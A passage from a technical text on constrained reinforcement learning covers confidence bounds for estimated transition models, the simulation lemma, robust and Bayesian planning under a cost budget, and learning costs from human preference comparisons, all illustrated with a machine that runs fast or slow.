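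Many algorithms replace the limit with a penalty. To compute the next policy, Ding and colleagues use the current policy as the reference and subtract $1/\eta$ times the divergence from it, where $\eta$ is a step size. (Their divergence takes the two policies in the opposite order.) Apart from some extra terms that stabilise the loop, the solution is to multiply the current probability of each action by $e^{\eta Q(s,a)}$ and rescale, where $Q(s,a)$ is the price-adjusted value of taking that action now and following the current policy afterwards. With two equally likely actions, a difference of 1 in $Q$ and $\eta = 0.1$, the better action's probability rises from 0.5 to 0.525.

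## Estimating the dynamics and bounding the error in predicted performance

"Always fast" has a value of 7.53 because the machine breaks in one fast step out of five. An operator who doesn't know that rate can do the same calculation with an estimate, but the result will have an error. To bound that error, the operator needs a limit on the error in each estimated probability and a way to convert those limits into a limit on the error in the value.

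### A model made of counts

The simplest estimate of a transition probability is the observed frequency. Let $N(s,a)$ be the number of times the data contain action $a$ in state $s$, and $N(s,a,s')$ the number of those times that led to $s'$. The empirical transition model is

$$\widehat P(s' \mid s,a) = \frac{N(s,a,s')}{N(s,a)}.$$

Putting $\widehat P$ into the Bellman equation gives an estimated value $\widehat V$ and, with costs in place of rewards, an estimated cost value. If the dynamics may differ between the $H$ steps of an episode, each step needs its own counts, as in *Mathematical methods of reinforcement learning* (2026). This spreads the same data over $H$ times as many estimates.

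Suppose an operator has run the machine fast 100 times, has seen 20 breakdowns and already knows everything else about it. With $q$ for the breakdown probability of "fast", the matrix calculation gives the value and cost value of "always fast":

$$V(q) = \frac{0.55}{0.055 + 0.09q}, \qquad V_c(q) = \frac{0.9q}{0.055 + 0.09q}$$

The estimate $\hat q = 0.2$ is exactly right, but the operator can't know that. "Always fast" meets the budget of 1.5 only if $q$ is at most 0.108, so the operator wants to know whether 20 breakdowns in 100 trials rule out a rate that low.

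The estimated value is also slightly biased. Because $V(q)$ is convex, the effects of overestimating and underestimating $q$ don't cancel, and $\widehat V$ is about 0.02 too high on average over many data sets of 100 trials. This bias is small compared with the standard deviation of $\widehat V$, which is about 0.37.

### How far an observed frequency can be off

Hoeffding's inequality gives the simplest limit. Maurer and Pontil (2009), in *Empirical Bernstein Bounds and Sample Variance Penalization*, state it for $n$ independent draws from one distribution on the interval from 0 to 1. The probability that the true mean exceeds the sample average by more than $\sqrt{\ln(1/\delta)/(2n)}$ is at most $\delta$. The same holds in the other direction, so allowing $\delta/2$ for each side gives, with probability at least $1-\delta$,

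$$|\hat q - q| \le \sqrt{\frac{\ln(2/\delta)}{2n}}.$$

For 100 trials and $\delta = 0.05$, the right side is 0.136, and the 95% interval for the breakdown probability runs from 0.064 to 0.336. For 1,000 trials with 200 breakdowns, the right side is 0.043, and the interval runs from 0.157 to 0.243. Ten times as much data makes the interval narrower by a factor of $\sqrt{10}$, or about 3.2.

The inequality assumes only that the trials are independent with the same breakdown probability, that outcomes lie in a known range, and that the sample size is chosen in advance. Because it assumes so little, it gives a wide interval. The usual normal approximation would give a narrower one, 0.12 to 0.28 for 100 trials, but its coverage is not guaranteed at a finite sample size.

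Hoeffding's limit is the same for every $q$, as if the outcomes always had the largest possible variance, 1/4. A machine that breaks with probability 0.05 has a variance of only $0.05 \times 0.95 = 0.0475$, so its frequency fluctuates much less. Bernstein-type inequalities take advantage of this. Nobody knows the true variance, so Maurer and Pontil use the sample variance $V_n$ in an "empirical Bernstein" bound. With probability at least $1-\delta$, the true mean exceeds the sample average by at most

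$$\sqrt{\frac{2V_n \ln(2/\delta)}{n}} + \frac{7\ln(2/\delta)}{3(n-1)}.$$

The square root contains the variance, and the last term accounts for the error in estimating it. With little data the last term dominates. For 20 breakdowns in 100 trials, the two-sided 95% limit is 0.22, compared with 0.136 from Hoeffding. It becomes smaller than Hoeffding's limit after about 3,500 trials of "fast", but after only about 200 of "slow". The gain is largest for events that never occur in the data, because the sample variance is then zero and the limit shrinks as $1/n$ instead of $1/\sqrt n$. After 1,000 trials without a breakdown, the limit is 0.010, compared with 0.043 from Hoeffding.

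A state with many possible successors calls for a limit on the whole distribution. The usual measure is the L1 distance,

$$\|\widehat P - P\|_1 = \sum_{s'} |\widehat P(s' \mid s,a) - P(s' \mid s,a)|,$$

which is 0 for identical distributions and 2 for distributions with no successor in common. Weissman's inequality says that for $k$ possible successors,

$$\Pr\big(\|\widehat P - P\|_1 \ge \varepsilon\big) \le (2^k - 2)\, e^{-n\varepsilon^2/2}.$$

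The factor $2^k - 2$ counts the sets of successors whose observed frequency can differ from their true probability, which is every set except the empty set and the full set. The L1 distance is twice the largest of these differences, so applying Hoeffding's inequality to each set and adding up the failure probabilities gives the formula. *Reinforcement Learning in a Birth and Death Process* (2023) uses the case of three successors, where the factor is 6. The machine has two, so the factor is 2 and the 95% limit after 100 trials is 0.272. This is twice the Hoeffding limit because the L1 distance includes both the error in the breakdown probability and the equal error in the probability of staying in the working state.

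With 100 possible successors and 100 trials, the limit is 1.20 out of a maximum of 2, which gives almost no information. Often only a few successors are possible, but the formula needs an upper bound on their number. Bourel, Maillard and Talebi (2020), in *Tightening Exploration in Upper Confidence Reinforcement Learning*, point out that without further knowledge this bound has to be the number of all states. They therefore bound each transition probability separately, which doesn't require the number of successors. *Near-optimal Optimistic Reinforcement Learning using Empirical Bernstein Inequalities* (2019) compares the two approaches for a next state that never appears in the data. With $S$ states, an L1 set could allow it a probability of order $\sqrt{S/n}$, while variance-based bounds on individual probabilities allow only order $1/n$. Mardia, Jiao and colleagues (2018), in *Concentration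 Inequalities for the Empirical Distribution of Discrete Distributions*, tighten the L1 bounds, but for sparse transitions most of the practical gain comes from bounding each probability separately.

### Many estimates, and data that the agent chose

A value depends on many estimated probabilities, and the probability that at least one of their intervals fails is at most the sum of the separate failure probabilities. This rule, the union bound, holds whether or not the failures are independent. With $S$ states and $A$ actions, allowing each state-action pair a failure probability of $\delta/(SA)$ keeps the total at or below $\delta$. The intervals widen slowly as the number of pairs grows because $\delta$ appears only inside a logarithm. For 10,000 pairs with 100 trials each, the Hoeffding limit rises from 0.136 to 0.254, which is a smaller burden than collecting the million trials.

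Data collection is adaptive when an agent chooses what to try next based on what it has seen. $N(s,a)$ is then random and depends on the outcomes. Suppose an operator gives up on "fast" after a few early breakdowns but keeps using it after a lucky start. Later trials can correct a breakdown estimate that starts too low, but not one that starts too high, so the recorded breakdown frequency is too high on average. The inequality for a fixed $n$ doesn't cover this case, because someone who checks the interval after every trial and chooses when to stop has many chances to find a misleading one.

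The repair in *Improved Analysis of UCRL2 with Empirical Bernstein Inequality* (Fruit, Pirotta and Lazaric, 2020) is to treat the next state seen on the $n$-th visit to a state-action pair as the $n$-th entry of an infinite list of independent next states. We can imagine the whole list being drawn in advance, since the agent's decisions affect only how many entries it sees. An interval that is valid for every $n$ at once is therefore valid at whatever $n$ the agent stops. Fruit and colleagues build such an interval by allowing a failure probability proportional to $1/n^2$ at each $n$. These probabilities have a finite sum, and a further union bound covers states, actions and next states.

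This kind of union bound over all $n$, applied to Hoeffding's inequality for the machine, widens the limit at 100 trials from 0.136 to 0.26. Bourel and colleagues use sharper inequalities that hold at all times simultaneously. For the machine, these give a limit of 0.174, which is about 28% wider than 0.136 but lets the operator stop at any time. *Provably Efficient Exploration in Reward Machines with Low Regret* (2024) uses such time-uniform versions of Weissman's and Bernstein's inequalities.

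A valid bound can be too loose to be useful if its constants are large. *Near-optimal Regret Bounds for Reinforcement Learning* (Jaksch, Ortner and Auer, 2010) introduced UCRL2, a learning algorithm that maintains confidence sets around its estimated model. At time $t$, its limit on the L1 error in the estimated transition probabilities is $\sqrt{14\,S \ln(2At/\delta)/N(s,a)}$. For the machine after 100 fast steps, this limit is 1.59, while the largest possible error is 2. Bourel and colleagues attribute UCRL2's long initial phase, in which it learns almost nothing, to such conservative intervals. Their variant shortened this phase by an order of magnitude in simulations, but some of the improvement came from a change to the planning step.

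### From model errors to a value error

The policy's true value and its estimated value satisfy two Bellman equations:

$$V = r + \gamma P V, \qquad \widehat V = \hat r + \gamma \widehat P \widehat V$$

Here $\hat r$ is the estimated reward, and the policy is the same in both. Subtracting the equations, then adding and subtracting $\gamma P \widehat V$, gives

$$V - \widehat V = (r - \hat r) + \gamma (P - \widehat P)\widehat V + \gamma P (V - \widehat V).$$

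The last term is the same difference one step later. Solving for it uses the inverse from the exact calculation, whose entries are expected discounted visits:

$$V - \widehat V = (I - \gamma P)^{-1}\Big[(r - \hat r) + \gamma (P - \widehat P)\widehat V\Big]$$

This is the value difference identity. It holds exactly, with no inequality so far. In terms of the occupancy measure $x(s,a)$, it reads

$$V^\pi - \widehat V^\pi = \sum_{s,a} x(s,a)\Big[r(s,a) - \hat r(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} \big(P(s' \mid s,a) - \widehat P(s' \mid s,a)\big)\widehat V(s')\Big].$$

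The expression in brackets is the model's one-step error. The total error is the sum of these one-step errors, weighted by how often the policy visits each pair in the real environment. An error in a pair that the policy never visits therefore has no effect. For example, uncertainty about "slow" doesn't affect the value of "always fast".

For the machine, $\widehat V$ is 7.534 in the working state and 6.164 in the broken state, a difference of 1.370. Suppose the true breakdown probability were 0.336 instead of 0.2. The one-step error in the working state would be $0.9 \times (-0.136) \times 1.370 = -0.167$. The machine would spend 6.45 discounted steps working, so the total error would be $-1.08$, which agrees with the direct calculation, $6.45 - 7.53$.

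To turn the identity into a general bound, let $\varepsilon_R$ be the largest reward error, $\varepsilon_P$ the largest L1 transition error, and let rewards lie between 0 and $R_{\max}$. The probabilities in $P$ and $\widehat P$ both add up to 1, so subtracting a constant from $\widehat V$ does not change the inner sum. Subtracting the midpoint of its range shows that the inner sum is at most $\tfrac12 \varepsilon_P$ times the spread of $\widehat V$, the gap between its largest and smallest entries. The spread is at most $R_{\max}/(1-\gamma)$, and the visits add up to $1/(1-\gamma)$. This gives the simulation lemma:

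$$|V^\pi - \widehat V^\pi| \le \frac{\varepsilon_R}{1-\gamma} + \frac{\gamma\, \varepsilon_P R_{\max}}{2(1-\gamma)^2}$$

One factor of $1/(1-\gamma)$ is the number of discounted steps in which an error can occur. A reward error has only this factor because it changes the total by $\varepsilon_R$ each time and doesn't affect later rewards. A transition error puts the agent in the wrong state, which can change all its later rewards, and the second factor bounds that change. For this reason, *A Survey on Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2022) treats the transition model as the more serious source of error.

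The square makes the error bound grow quickly with the horizon. Raising $\gamma$ from 0.9 to 0.99 multiplies the transition term by 110, while the range of possible values grows only tenfold. To keep the error bound at the same fraction of that range, $\varepsilon_P$ must be 11 times smaller, which takes about 121 times as much data per state-action pair.

### Why the general bound is loose

After 100 trials the machine has $\varepsilon_P = 0.272$, and the lemma bounds the error by $0.9 \times 0.272/0.02 = 12.2$. Even without data, we know the value lies between 0 and 10, so this bound is useless.

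Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, trace part of the problem to the way the usual proof accumulates errors. It charges for a misplaced share $\varepsilon_P/2$ of the probability at every step. For the machine that is 13.6% per step, so after eight steps the proof has charged for 109% of the probability. Lobel and Parr instead track the overlap between the two models' distributions over states. At least a fraction $1 - \varepsilon_P/2$ of the overlap survives each step, so after $t$ steps the overlap is at least $(1-\varepsilon_P/2)^t$. It can shrink towards zero but never becomes negative. For rewards between 0 and 1, their bound is

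$$|V^\pi - \widehat V^\pi| \le \frac{1}{1-\gamma} - \frac{1-\varepsilon_R}{1 - \gamma(1 - \varepsilon_P/2)}.$$

For the machine, this bound is 5.5 instead of 12.2. The bound never exceeds the range of possible values, and they prove that no better one exists in terms of $\varepsilon_R$, $\varepsilon_P$ and $\gamma$ alone. Their proof compares an environment that gives a reward of 1 at every step with a model of it that has probability $\varepsilon_P/2$ per step of permanently entering a state with zero reward.

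*Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning* (2026) cites this result as a sign that progress has to come from how the model is learned rather than from a tighter analysis. That conclusion is too strong for a user who has an estimated model in hand. The worst case needs a state with no exit, and the machine doesn't have one. A breakdown lowers its value by only 1.37, because the repair takes two steps on average. Using this spread in place of $R_{\max}/(1-\gamma) = 10$ reduces the bound to

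$$\frac{\gamma}{1-\gamma} \cdot \frac{\varepsilon_P}{2} \cdot 1.370 = 9 \times 0.136 \times 1.370 = 1.67.$$

The operator can compute this number because it uses the spread of the estimated values, not the true ones. With a single unknown, an even simpler method is to put both ends of the interval for $q$ into the formulas for $V(q)$ and $V_c(q)$.

| Quantity, at 95% confidence | 20 breakdowns in 100 trials | 200 breakdowns in 1,000 trials |
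|---|---|---|
| Breakdown probability of "fast" | 0.064 to 0.336 | 0.157 to 0.243 |
| Value of "always fast" | 6.45 to 9.05 | 7.16 to 7.96 |
| Cost value of "always fast" | 0.95 to 3.55 | 2.04 to 2.84 |
| Value error, simulation lemma | 12.2 | 3.87 |
| Value error, bound of Lobel and Parr | 5.5 | 2.8 |
| Value error, using the spread | 1.67 | 0.53 |

After 100 trials, the operator can't tell from this method whether "always fast" meets the budget of 1.5. After 1,000 trials, the method shows that the policy exceeds the budget by at least a third. The simulation lemma couldn't settle the question even then, because it bounds the cost value only between 0 and 6.3. The spread-based bound is nearly as tight as the direct calculation, whose largest deviations from 7.53 are 1.52 and 0.42, and it also works with thousands of unknown probabilities.

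### Using the variance, and why planning gets in the way

The spread is itself a worst-case measure. If the next state is almost always one of several with similar values, an estimate of the average next value is accurate even when one rare successor has a very different value. The relevant measure is then the variance of the next state's value, which for "fast" is $0.2 \times 0.8 \times 1.370^2 = 0.30$. A Bernstein bound with this variance gives a value error of 1.49 after 100 trials, compared with 1.67 from the spread. The improvement is small for the machine because an event with probability 0.2 is not particularly rare.

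The gain is larger over long horizons. In an episode of $H$ steps with rewards between 0 and 1, the value function can have a standard deviation of order $H$ at a single step, and assuming this at every step gives an error of order $H^2$. But the variances at all the steps add up to no more than the variance of the episode's total reward, which is at most $H^2/4$. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the standard deviations then add up to at most $H^{1.5}/2$ on average. At $H = 100$, this is smaller by a factor of 10, ignoring constants.

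*Near-Optimal Sample Complexity for Online Constrained MDPs* (Liu, Li and Yang, 2026) describes how replacing every future value with its maximum, $H$, loosens the bound on regret, the total reward a learning algorithm loses relative to the optimum over $K$ episodes. Analyses that do this give regret bounds of order $\sqrt{S^2AH^4K}$, while the known lower bound is of order $\sqrt{SAH^3K}$. With $S = 100$ states and $H = 100$ steps per episode, these differ by a factor of 100.

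People accept the looser bound because Bernstein's inequality applies to an average of independent numbers. Here those numbers are the values of the observed next states, so the value function can't depend on those observations. The true value function of a policy chosen beforehand meets this requirement, and a second form of the identity uses it, with true values and estimated visits in place of estimated values and true visits. But if the agent picks its policy by planning in the estimated model, both the policy and its true value function depend on the data. A model error that makes some state look attractive then also makes the agent go there.

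In an ordinary episodic MDP, the planner works backwards from the last step. With separate counts for each step, the value function for step $h+1$ depends only on data from later steps, so it can be separated from the estimate for step $h$. Liu and colleagues explain that a budget breaks this structure, because the expected cost of the whole episode determines which policies are allowed, so every choice depends on all the estimates. They restore the backward structure with the Lagrangian form, in which each multiplier $\lambda$ defines an ordinary planning problem. Since $\lambda$ could take infinitely many values, they round it to a finite grid and apply a union bound over the grid points.

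The spread-based bound avoids this difficulty. Its L1 limit restricts the whole distribution, so the bound holds for any value function, including one computed from the same data.

### The worst case over plausible models

The set of plausible models contains every transition model whose probabilities lie within the confidence limits. With probability at least $1-\delta$, this set contains the true model, in which case a policy's true value lies between its lowest and highest values over the set. For the machine, each $q$ in the confidence interval gives one plausible model, and the ranges in the table run from the worst case to the best case over that interval.

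When each state-action pair has its own separate limits, a modified Bellman calculation can find the worst case without trying every model in the set, which would be infeasible with many states. At each iteration, it uses the permitted probabilities for each pair that give the lowest expected value of the next state. With an L1 limit, this means moving up to $\varepsilon_P/2$ of probability mass from the highest-value successors to the lowest-value one. UCRL2 instead uses the most favourable model in the set, because optimism leads it to explore.

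The same set applies to every policy, so the range for a policy stays valid even if the agent chose that policy after looking at the data. This matters for planning under a budget. Suppose the operator treats $\hat q$ as the truth and computes the constrained optimum. If the 100 trials contain fewer than 20 breakdowns, the estimate is too low, so the computed policy runs fast too often and its true cost exceeds 1.5. This happens in 46% of data sets.

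The alternative is to require the policy to stay within the budget under every plausible model. After 20 breakdowns in 100 trials, the policy must satisfy the budget even at $q = 0.336$, so the probability of running fast can be at most 0.20, compared with the optimal 0.386. The true value of this policy is 6.02, which is 0.39 below the constrained optimum of 6.41. After 1,000 trials, the limit is 0.30 and the value is 6.23, a loss of 0.18. In exchange for the lower value, the operator has at least 95% confidence of staying within the budget.

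Lobel and Parr show that, without a budget, the policy that is optimal in the estimated model falls short of the true optimum by at most twice the value error when it runs in the real environment. Their argument requires this policy to have at least as high a value in the estimated model as the truly optimal policy. With a budget, this condition can fail, because the best policy that truly meets the budget may appear to exceed it in the estimated model. In the machine example, that policy appears to exceed the budget whenever the trials contain more than 20 breakdowns, which happens in 44% of data sets.

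The worst case can be too pessimistic because it sets every unknown to its least favourable plausible value at once. Suppose the repair probability is also unknown, and 50 of 100 repair attempts succeeded. With $\delta$ divided between the two estimates, the value of "always fast" ranges from 5.71 to 9.36. The lower end requires unusually bad samples of both breakdowns and repairs. As the number of unknowns grows into the thousands, such a coincidence becomes less likely and the range more pessimistic.

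### Posterior sampling

A Bayesian analyst represents uncertainty about the model as a probability distribution over possible models. The analyst chooses a prior before seeing the data, then uses Bayes' rule to update it to a posterior. A beta distribution is a convenient prior for a breakdown probability. Starting from a uniform prior, Beta(1, 1), and adding the 20 breakdowns and 80 successes gives the posterior Beta(21, 81). For a state with more than two possible successors, the analyst can use a Dirichlet distribution, which is also updated by adding counts. The analyst then draws a complete model from the posterior, computes the policy's value in it exactly, and repeats this many times. The spread of these values measures the uncertainty in the policy's value.

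For the machine, 95% of the draws of $q$ lie between 0.134 and 0.289. Over this range, the value of "always fast" lies between 6.79 and 8.21 and its cost value between 1.79 and 3.21. "Always fast" meets the budget in only 0.24% of the draws, so after 100 trials the analyst would conclude that it exceeds the budget, whereas the Hoeffding interval does not settle whether it does.

Much of this difference comes from the looseness of Hoeffding's inequality rather than from the Bayesian approach. The exact interval for a binomial probability, which has the same kind of guarantee as Hoeffding's, runs from 0.127 to 0.292 and also excludes 0.108. The approaches differ more fundamentally when several quantities are unknown. When both the breakdown and repair probabilities are unknown, the posterior range for the value is roughly 6.7 to 8.3, less than half as wide as the range from 5.71 to 9.36, because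 few posterior draws have extreme errors in both probabilities.

A valid 95% confidence set contains the truth in at least 95% of data sets, whatever the true machine is. A 95% posterior interval does so only on average over machines drawn from the prior, and for a particular machine it may fail almost every time. Suppose the analyst trusts the manufacturer and starts from Beta(1, 99), a belief that about 1% of fast steps cause a breakdown. After 20 breakdowns in 100 trials, the posterior interval is 0.07 to 0.15, which excludes the true value of 0.2. After 200 in 1,000, it is 0.16 to 0.21, which includes it. The prior's influence fades as data accumulate, but in a large problem many state-action pairs will have few visits, and the prior still determines their results.

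As a learning method, posterior sampling draws one model, follows that model's best policy for an episode and then updates the posterior. Bourel and colleagues mention earlier experiments in which it clearly outperformed UCRL2. They also note that most of its guarantees in their average-reward setting are Bayesian, meaning they hold on average over the prior. Their variant of UCRL2 with tighter intervals shows that UCRL2's poor results were partly due to its loose intervals, so those results are not a fair test of confidence sets in general.

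### Unvisited states, hidden variables and change

If the operator has never run the machine slow, the count is zero and the observed frequency is 0/0. Fruit and colleagues handle this by setting the interval to run from 0 to 1. The value of "always slow" then lies between 2.28 and 6, and its cost value between 0 and 6.21. These bounds are correct but too wide to be much use to the operator. The Bayesian posterior for "slow" is identical to the prior. Its average looks definite, but with a uniform prior, using it amounts to assuming that half of all slow steps break the machine.

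Both methods also need a complete list of states. If the machine can catch fire but the list has no state for that, no model in the set and no draw from the posterior will include a fire. Rare events are easy to miss, since one that happens in 1 of 1,000 steps has a 90% chance of not appearing in 100 steps. Bourel and colleagues warn against restricting the model to the successor states that appear in the data, because omitting the others may cause an uncontrolled error in the value. Their algorithm starts from the observed successors and adds others until the remaining error is small.

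A hidden variable does more damage because it is hard to detect in the data. Suppose "fast" breaks the machine with probability 0.05 when it is cool and 0.35 when it is hot, but the log doesn't record temperature. If half of the logged fast steps took place while the machine was hot, the overall frequency of breakage is about 0.2, which depends on how the operator ran the machine as well as on the machine itself. A policy that always runs fast and keeps the machine hot faces a rate of 0.35, and its value is 6.36, below the range of 6.45 to 9.05. More data make this worse, since with 1,000 trials both the confidence interval and the posterior concentrate around 0.2. The trials are also no longer independent, because one hot step tends to follow another. The logged state therefore lacks the Markov property, and the Bellman equation for the estimated model doesn't describe how the machine behaves.

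Change over time breaks the assumption that all trials share one probability. If the machine wears out while the data accumulate, pooling old and new trials gives an estimate between the old and new breakdown rates, with an interval that narrows as if the rate were constant. Dropping old data reduces this error but leaves a smaller sample. Jaksch and colleagues prove a guarantee for a modified version of UCRL2 in an environment that changes a fixed number of times. Over $T$ steps, its regret bound grows as $T^{2/3}$, compared with $T^{1/2}$ in a fixed environment, which is ten times as much at a million steps, ignoring constants. The guarantee requires the dynamics to stay constant between changes, so it doesn't cover a machine that wears out a little with every step.

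## Estimating performance when the feedback must be learned

So far the operator has known what every step earns and costs. Suppose instead that each broken step produces a repair bill between 0 and 2, and that the operator doesn't know the bills average 1. The natural estimate is the average of the observed bills, and Hoeffding's inequality bounds its error as it did for breakdown frequencies. After 100 bills, the 95% limit on the error is 0.272. "Always fast" spends 2.466 discounted steps broken, so if the observed bills average 1 and the operator knows the dynamics, the 95% interval for the cost value is 1.80 to 3.14, which is enough to show that the policy exceeds the budget of 1.5. When the breakdown rate was unknown, 100 fast steps were not enough to show this.

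Theorists often treat numerical feedback as the easier part to learn. A reward is one number per state-action pair, whereas a transition is a distribution over all possible next states. Reward errors also lack the knock-on effect that gives transition errors a second factor of the effective horizon in the simulation lemma. The difference is visible in the algorithm of Li, Shu and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, which steers exploration towards uncertain pairs by adding a bonus for uncertainty. After $N$ visits to a pair, with $S$ states and $H$ steps per episode, the bonuses are

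$$\text{reward: } \sqrt{\frac{2\ln(\cdot)}{N}}, \qquad \text{transition: } H\sqrt{\frac{8S\ln(\cdot)}{N}}.$$

The logarithms in the two bonuses are nearly equal, so the transition bonus is about $2H\sqrt{S}$ times the reward bonus before the algorithm caps them. With 100 states and 100 steps, this factor is 2,000. Part of the factor comes from assuming the largest possible future value at every step, so the real gap is smaller.

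### When averaging fails

Estimating the average bill requires enough observations, and the policy determines how fast they arrive. In the long run, "always fast" takes about 350 steps to produce 100 bills, and "always slow" takes about 1,100. Rare costs take longer to estimate. A fire that costs 500 and happens once in 1,000 broken steps adds 0.5 to the average bill, but the operator has to observe about 3,000 broken steps to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one.

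Delayed feedback makes it hard to tell how much each step contributed. Suppose the operator learns only the total output of each run, and a run with 60 fast and 40 slow steps produces 84. Rewards of 1 per fast step and 0.6 per slow step would give this total, but so would 0.84 for every step. A second run with a different mix of speeds would distinguish these explanations, but more runs with the same mix would not. The uncertainty is greater if feedback for one action is missing. If nobody recorded the output at slow speed, and rewards lie between 0 and 1, the value of "always slow" could be anything from 0 to 9.24.

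Wrong feedback is worse because it can't be detected from the data. If the accounts omit 40% of every repair bill, the estimated cost value of "always fast" converges to 1.48, just under the budget, while the true value is 2.47. More data only narrows the interval around 1.48.

### What comparisons can and cannot determine

Often nobody can put a number on a run, but people can say which of two runs they prefer. Developers train language models on such judgments, a method called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). The most common model of the answers is due to Bradley and Terry. If runs $\tau_1$ and $\tau_0$ have total rewards $R(\tau_1)$ and $R(\tau_0)$, an evaluator prefers $\tau_1$ with probability

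$$\Pr(\tau_1 \succ \tau_0) = \sigma\big(R(\tau_1) - R(\tau_0)\big), \qquad \sigma(x) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-x}}.$$

The link function $\sigma$ turns a difference in reward into a probability. Liu, Kline and Wei (2026), in *Policy Gradient Primal-Dual Method for Safe Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, explain that if an evaluator perceives each total with a random error, the distribution of the errors determines the link. Normal errors give a different link from the Gumbel errors behind the Bradley–Terry model.

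Solving for the difference gives the log-odds, $R(\tau_1) - R(\tau_0) = \ln\frac{p}{1-p}$. Suppose 100 evaluators independently compare the same two runs and 70 prefer the first. The estimated difference is $\ln(0.7/0.3) = 0.85$. Hoeffding's 95% interval for the probability is 0.564 to 0.836, which converts to 0.26 to 1.63 for the difference. This interval extends further above the estimate than below it because the log-odds rise more steeply as $p$ approaches 1. If 99 of the 100 evaluators prefer the first run, the interval for the difference starts at 1.77 and has no upper limit. Comparisons between runs of similar quality are therefore the most informative about the size of a difference.

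Comparisons between complete runs give no information about the level of the cost. Suppose evaluators compare runs of the machine by total cost and tend to prefer the one with the lower cost. Adding 0.1 to the cost of every step, whether the machine is working or broken, raises the discounted total of every run by exactly 1. The differences between runs stay the same, and so does the probability of every possible answer, so no number of comparisons can distinguish the two cost functions. But the cost value of "always slow" rises from 0.76, which is within the budget, to 1.76, which is not.

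*Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) proves that infinitely many such comparisons determine the reward of every reachable transition except for an added term $\gamma\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$, where $\Phi$ is any function of the state that takes the same value $k$ in every starting state. Setting $\Phi = -1$ everywhere gives the extra 0.1 per step. Over a whole run, the added terms cancel in sequence and leave $-k$. The comparisons therefore determine the difference in value between two given policies, but they don't determine the constrained optimum, because it depends on which policies meet the budget.

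Even the estimated differences in reward depend on the noise model. If the log-odds of an evaluator's choice are twice the difference in reward, rather than equal to it as the model assumes, then 70 wins in 100 indicate a difference of 0.42 instead of 0.85. Skalse and colleagues also prove that evaluators who never make mistakes reveal less than noisy ones. Answers without mistakes give only the order of the runs, while a noisy evaluator's error rate shows how far apart two runs are.

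Not knowing the level of the rewards can matter when the agent's actions decide when a run ends. Adding a constant to every reward can then change the best policy, although it doesn't when all runs have the same length. If each step in a maze earns −0.1, the agent should leave quickly, and if each step earns +0.1, it should stay. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (2022) proves that, in tasks where the agent can end the run, two reward functions that differ by a constant can have different optimal policies even though they give identical preference probabilities.

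### Adding an absolute judgment

One way to find the level is to have evaluators compare fragments of runs, including an empty one. If they prefer the empty fragment to one broken step 73% of the time, the step's cost is $\ln(0.73/0.27) \approx 1$. Another way is to ask them whether a single run is acceptable. Liu, Kline and Wei treat this question as a comparison with an imaginary run whose total cost equals the budget. If a run of the machine has total cost $C$ and the budget is $b$, evaluators then call it acceptable with probability $\sigma(b - C)$. With a budget of 1.5, a run with a cost of 0.5 passes 73% of the time, and a run with a cost of 1.5 passes half of the time.

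However, the share of "acceptable" answers doesn't show whether a policy stays within the budget. If nine in ten runs of one policy cost 1 and the tenth costs 10, its average cost is 1.9, which is over the budget, but 56% of the answers are "acceptable". A policy whose runs all cost 1.45 stays within the budget but gets only 51%. To estimate an expected cost, the operator has to ask several evaluators about each run, convert their answers into a cost, and only then average over runs.

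The conversion works badly for high-cost runs, which matter most. Against a run that costs 1, evaluators reject a run that costs 5 in 98.2% of comparisons and one that costs 10 in 99.99%, a difference of fewer than two answers in 100. A learned cost function that assigns 5 instead of 10 to the high-cost run will therefore fit the comparisons almost as well as the true function. It puts the average cost of the first policy at 1.4 instead of 1.9, so the policy appears to meet the budget. *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Preference-based Constraint Inference* (Li, Ruan and Geng, 2026) identifies this problem in Bradley–Terry models of cost. It argues that costs in safety problems typically have a heavy tail, because one failure tends to cause others, while the learned costs are distributed roughly symmetrically.

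Their remedy is a "dead zone". During training, the model must give every run that evaluators labelled unsafe a cost above the threshold by a set margin. They prove that this gives the learned costs a heavier upper tail. The proof doesn't show that the average learned cost then equals the true average, so somebody has to choose the margin as a safety factor. With too small a margin, the model still underestimates the risk, and too large a margin rules out acceptable policies.

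### Inferring a constraint from an expert's behaviour

Sometimes the only evidence about a constraint is the behaviour of someone who respects it. In inverse constrained reinforcement learning, the learner knows the reward, observes an expert's policy and looks for a cost function that would make this policy optimal. The learner infers the constraint from opportunities for more reward that the expert passed up. Suppose an experienced operator always runs the machine slow. Taking one fast step and then staying slow is worth 5.81, while always staying slow is worth 5.55, so the operator gives up 0.26. If the operator is maximising reward, some constraint must rule out "fast".

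The behaviour doesn't show which constraint applies. There may be a ban on running fast, perhaps because of noise, or a budget of 0.756 on discounted downtime, which "always slow" uses up exactly. The two constraints can allow different behaviour when the machine changes. If a new repair crew fixes every breakdown in one step, the downtime budget allows the machine to run fast in 27% of its working steps, while the ban still allows none. A learner that picks the wrong constraint will then either lose reward or violate the real one.

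*Provably Efficient Exploration in Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Yue, Li and Liu, 2024) therefore estimates the whole set of cost functions that fit the expert's behaviour, keeping only the constraints needed to explain it. If an action would have earned no more than the expert's choice, the method infers no violation from it, because reward alone explains why the expert avoided it. This rule is reasonable for explaining behaviour but less suited to safety, because an action can be both dangerous and unrewarding, and the method would then attribute the expert's avoidance to reward-seeking.

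Errors in the estimated dynamics and expert policy both cause errors in the inferred costs. The bound of Yue and colleagues multiplies the error in the estimated reward advantage (the extra reward an action would bring) by up to $C_{\max}$ divided by the smallest positive advantage. For the machine with $C_{\max} = 1$, this factor is 3.8. If running fast for one step brought only 0.01 more reward, the factor would be 100. The method also assumes that the expert is optimal, so if an operator ran slow out of habit, it would infer a constraint that doesn't exist.

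### Rewards that no data can reveal

Every method above assumes that the feedback leaves some trace in the data. Kosoy (2019), in *Reinforcement learning with imperceptible rewards*, gives a small example in which it leaves none. There are three states: a starting state with reward 1/2, a good state with reward 1 and a bad state with reward 0. The agent has two actions, A and B, and always makes the same observation, whatever the state. It knows the rewards of the states but not which of two environments it is in:

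- In the first environment, A always leads to the good state and B to the bad one.
- In the second, A always leads to the bad state and B to the good one.

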